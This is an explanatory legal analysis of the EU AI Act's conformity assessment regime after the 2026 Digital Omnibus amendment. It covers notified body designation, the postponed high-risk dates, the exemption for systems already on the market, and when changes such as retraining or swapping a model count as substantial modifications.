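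The exemption for devices that hospitals make for their own use may matter more. These devices also need no notified body, and MDCG lists them as not high-risk under Article 6(1). A hospital that met the exemption's conditions could build the fracture software itself and use it on its patients without an AI Act conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment did not close either gap.

### Which notified bodies may do the work

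Notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act to assess AI, and none was known to have one by April 2026. Many notified bodies already assess ordinary medical devices. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from a German manufacturers' association, counted 51 under the Medical Devices Regulation, almost all authorised to assess software.

The new Article 43(3) lets notified bodies under the Section A laws assess AI against the Section 2 requirements before they have an AI Act designation. Their existing notification must show that an authority has checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and competence. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

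BSI questioned the competence condition when it commented on the proposal. Authorities had checked whether a medical notified body's staff could assess medical devices, but the AI Act's requirements did not yet exist. Team-NB was more confident because its members have assessed AI in medical devices for years. Both have a commercial interest in easy designation, which makes BSI's doubt more notable. Experience with diagnostic software helps a body judge accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the body can detect discrimination.

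It is also unclear how long the temporary power lasts. Recital 18 describes a power to assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end in late January 2028. Article 43(3) sets no end date for the power and gives the January date only as the deadline for applying for designation. The duties for AI in products start on 2 August 2028, so under the recital the power would expire six months before any manufacturer had to have an assessment. A notified body still waiting for its designation would then have to stop assessing AI.

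A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, so the better reading is that a body that has applied in time can continue while the authority decides. Annex XIV partly supports the stricter view, since it reserves assessments for bodies designated under the AI Act. A cautious notified body would apply well before the deadline.

The amendment is meant to make it easier to apply for designation. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and go through a unified assessment. Existing notified bodies can also use this route and reuse their documents. A body designated under several product laws applies only once, and its AI Act designation covers all of them. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the authority that handles product-law designations also handles the single application.

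However, notified bodies can use the single application only if the product law provides for one. BSI noted that the Medical Devices Regulation does not, because applications under it must specify activities defined in that Regulation. The legislators kept the condition, so notified bodies for medical devices may have to file separate applications until the device law changes.

Team-NB had been warning about delays since early 2025. It preferred to extend its members' existing designations for medical software, since full designation under the AI Act would take too long. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that by October the association feared a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" AI regulation. The European Commission listed delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems that prompted its proposal. BVMed asked for at least 24 more months, and the legislators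 granted 12 for AI in products.

In a statement on the Digital Omnibus, the association Team-NB predicted that designation procedures might not start until early 2027, after the necessary EU and national rules were in place. That would leave less than two years to designate the notified bodies and then assess the devices. Team-NB considers this too little time and expects bottlenecks towards the end. The legislators removed one obstacle by putting the designation codes directly into Annex XIV, but member states still have to set up their own procedures.

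The temporary power does more to relieve the shortage, because existing notified bodies can start assessing AI devices while their applications are pending. How much time it saves depends on whether authorities follow the article or the recital. If they follow the recital, a notified body that applies on the last day will have about six months to obtain its designation and finish its clients' assessments before the duties begin.

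## When do the duties start, and which changes require a new assessment?

The 2024 Regulation set the start of the high-risk duties at 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 43, kept their original dates.

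| What applies | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on designating notified bodies (Chapter III, Section 4) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Conformity assessment procedures, including Article 43 (Section 5) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Classification, requirements and duties for Annex III systems (Sections 1 to 3) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
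| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

### How the dates moved

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025), a law firm's summary, links the reform to the need to align the Act's rollout with technical standards. Under the proposal, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and those for products twelve months after. Even without that confirmation, they would have begun by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

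Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept only the latest dates. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026) and reached a provisional agreement with the Council on 7 May. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published shortly afterwards, already used the new dates, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

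With fixed dates, companies know when they must be ready, but the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing. The Commission's plan would probably have led to much the same result. To start the Annex III duties before December 2027, the Commission would have had to confirm by early June 2027 that the support was ready. By December 2026, only one AI Act standard was known to have been cited in the Official Journal.

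The European Union's legislators argued in recitals 2 and 40 of the amending regulation that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs more than was justified, because standards and national authorities were running late. The standards bodies had missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. Many governments were also late in setting up their national authorities. Hanane Taidi, head of the assessment companies' association TIC Council, explained in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that her members could not become notified bodies until those authorities existed.

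AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises a joint analysis in which nine civil-society organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, object that the delay leaves people unprotected. Workplaces, schools, police forces and public services already use AI systems, and potentially harmful ones now have longer to reach the market without meeting the Act's rules on risk management, documentation and human oversight. The organisations also fear a precedent, because powerful companies could treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. Data protection and equality law still protect job applicants, but neither requires the maker of a tool that ranks applicants to complete an assessment like the one in Article 43 before selling it.

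The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes nearly the opposite complaint in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), where she considers the Act too demanding and the delay a way of buying time. The same standards have to serve healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one sector may mean little in another, and a later deadline does not change that. Notified bodies with the right competence may also remain scarce. Companies now waiting for a standard could still lack one when the duties begin.

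This criticism is strongest for biometric systems, which need either standards or a notified body before they can go on sale. A CV-screening tool needs neither, so its maker benefits from the extra months even if the standards arrive late.

### Why no provider has to undergo an assessment yet

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 43 is in Section 5, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page shows, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 43(2), read alone, might seem to require every maker of exam-grading software to assess its product now.

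Article 43 does not yet require anyone to carry out a conformity assessment, because it depends on rules that have not started to apply. Until the classification rules in Section 1 apply, no system is legally high-risk. Section 2 contains the requirements against which a provider would assess its system. Article 16, in Section 3, contains the obligation to put a high-risk system through the Article 43 procedure before it goes on sale or into use.

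A company that plans to launch a new Annex III system in early December 2027 will have to do most of the work beforehand, because the assessment must come before the first sale.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system placed on the market or put into use before the duties begin is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The bans in Article 5 still apply to it.

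The 2024 text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The amendment replaced that date with "the date of application of Chapter III", which is imprecise because the chapter's sections start at different times. Recital 39 refers to systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, so the cut-off is best read as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

According to Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off can keep selling other units of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same.

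Suppose two companies develop similar CV-screening tools for private employers. One starts selling in November 2027, so it needs no conformity assessment and can keep selling the same version to new customers after 2027. The other starts selling in January 2028, so it must first complete internal control and the formalities that follow. Only the second company must have technical documentation for an authority to inspect, even though both tools could reject the same applicant for the same bad reason.

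The result differs for systems intended for public authorities. If the November tool were meant for city councils, the provider and the councils would have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design never changed.

Article 111(2) strengthens the civil-society objection, because the sixteen extra months also enlarge the group of systems that may never need an assessment and give companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design. It is unclear how many systems will benefit for long, since most AI products need regular updates. Under Recital 177 of the 2024 Regulation, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Because the provider of an exempt tool had no initial conformity assessment in which to plan its updates, it may lose the exemption through a change that an assessed competitor could make without a new assessment.

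### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment if anyone substantially modifies a high-risk system that has already been through one. This applies even if the modified system stays with the organisation that already uses it.

Article 3(23) defines the term. A change after market entry is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and if, in addition, it does at least one of two things:

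- it affects the system's compliance with the Section 2 requirements;
- it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The word "affects" is broad, and Recital 128 is broader still. It covers changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. On a literal reading, an ordinary technical migration could require a new assessment.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, proposes drawing on the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, for example by creating a new hazard or raising the level of risk. Software updates that do not affect compliance can count as maintenance. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which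 would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial change. Still, the Blue Guide's test is easier to apply than the one in recital 128, and the recital refers to the established notion of substantial modification in product law.

According to the Blue Guide, a manufacturer carrying out a new assessment does not have to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects the change does not affect.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the documentation for a ranking tool that learns from recruiters' decisions could state what the tool may learn from, how much its accuracy may change and when the provider will stop the learning. The rule does not cover changes beyond those limits.

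A provider therefore has an incentive to describe future changes broadly. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because the scope of the first assessment determines how often later ones are needed. Under internal control, the provider sets the limits of these planned changes and also decides whether a later change exceeds them.

The notified body decides whether a change to a biometric system it has certified requires a new conformity assessment. Under point 4.7 of Annex VII, the provider must report any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the notified body approves the change without a new assessment, it issues a supplement to the certificate. Article 43(3) does not extend point 4.7 to regulated products, so the product laws' own rules on changes apply to those products.

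### Who becomes the provider after a change

Under Article 25, a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. The same happens if it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The new provider then has to arrange the conformity assessment, and the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system.

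In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If these changes were not foreseen in the initial assessment, they probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes a provider.

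The retailer will need information that only the vendor has. The 2026 amendment specifies that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Failure to cooperate can now lead to a fine. An original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception suits a general-purpose chatbot but makes little sense for the retailer's vendor, whose tool was high-risk from the start.

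Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. The original provider might learn that a customer has taken over its role only when the customer asks for documents or something goes wrong.

### Three changes to a CV-screening tool

**Routine retraining.** Suppose the vendor retrains its tool every year on the latest twelve months of applications. It planned for this in its initial assessment and limited the difference in error rates between older and younger candidates to four percentage points. If the retrained tool has a gap of three points and stays within its other limits, the vendor doesn't need a new assessment. If the gap is seven points, the result is outside the plan, and the vendor must correct the model or reassess the system before releasing it. Without a plan, the vendor would have to judge whether the new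 figures affect compliance with no limit of its own to compare them against.

**A new purpose.** Moving the tool from recruitment to promotion decisions takes it from one use listed in Annex III to another, which Schnurr considers a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer still ranks only outside applicants but extends the tool from shop assistants to all its vacancies. Both uses are recruitment, but Article 3(23) refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, and a tool tested on applications for shop jobs may work badly for accountants. If the assessment covered only entry-level roles, it is safer to treat the extension as a new purpose.

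If the vendor's tool runs on another company's language model and the vendor switches to a newer version, the change may require a new assessment even if the new version ranks candidates more accurately on average, because it may make different mistakes or treat some groups worse. The rule for systems that continue to learn does not cover this change, since the vendor has replaced the model. The vendor could argue that it planned for upgrades, but merely mentioning future models in a plan does not establish how they will behave. The argument is more convincing if the plan sets the tests and limits each new model must pass. Without such a plan, a swap that significantly changes the rankings will usually require a new assessment.

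The rule does not cover some effects because the system that fails has not itself been modified. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risks of surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds for patients recovering on the ward. The first vendor updates its system as planned, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its maker used to validate it, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. The combination has become riskier, although neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

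Small updates raise a similar problem because several of them may add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic checks for cumulative changes, although the checks would add to providers' costs.

### When is an updated system still the same system?

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats substantial modification as a version of an old philosophical question: how much can a thing change and remain the same thing? Ferrario's answer builds on a theory of human-made objects by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. An AI system remains the same over time if three things stay the same:

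- its function;
- its "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements it must meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
- its "trustworthiness level", a combined measure of how well it meets them.

Ferrario applies this to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Under Ferrario's test, the system is new because the requirements it must meet have changed, unless the provider planned the changes in advance.

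The example shows why stable accuracy does not prove that a system is unchanged. However, the theory has two weaknesses as a legal test. It requires the trustworthiness level to stay the same, so even a small improvement could produce a new system. A gain in accuracy could also offset a loss of fairness in the combined measure, whereas the AI Act requires a system to meet each of the Section 2 requirements. Ferrario presents the work as a conceptual aid, not a validated compliance procedure.

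The paper also points out that the Act contains no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same. This matters if an authority finds a fault in one version of a product and has to decide whether to withdraw the others. Since July 2026 it has also mattered for Article 111(2). A vendor could sell a CV tool to a supermarket in November 2027 and a differently configured one to a bank in 2028, and describe both as the same "type and model". Recital 39 does not explain how to check that claim for software.

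Official guidance could settle many of these cases. In the notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned guidelines on substantial modification for 2026. They were still forthcoming when Schnurr wrote in June, and no draft or final version is known to have appeared by early December. Schnurr recommends listing changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and points to two precedents. The EU's guidance on medical devices has examples and a flowchart for software changes, and the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, applies an almost identical definition to software updates.
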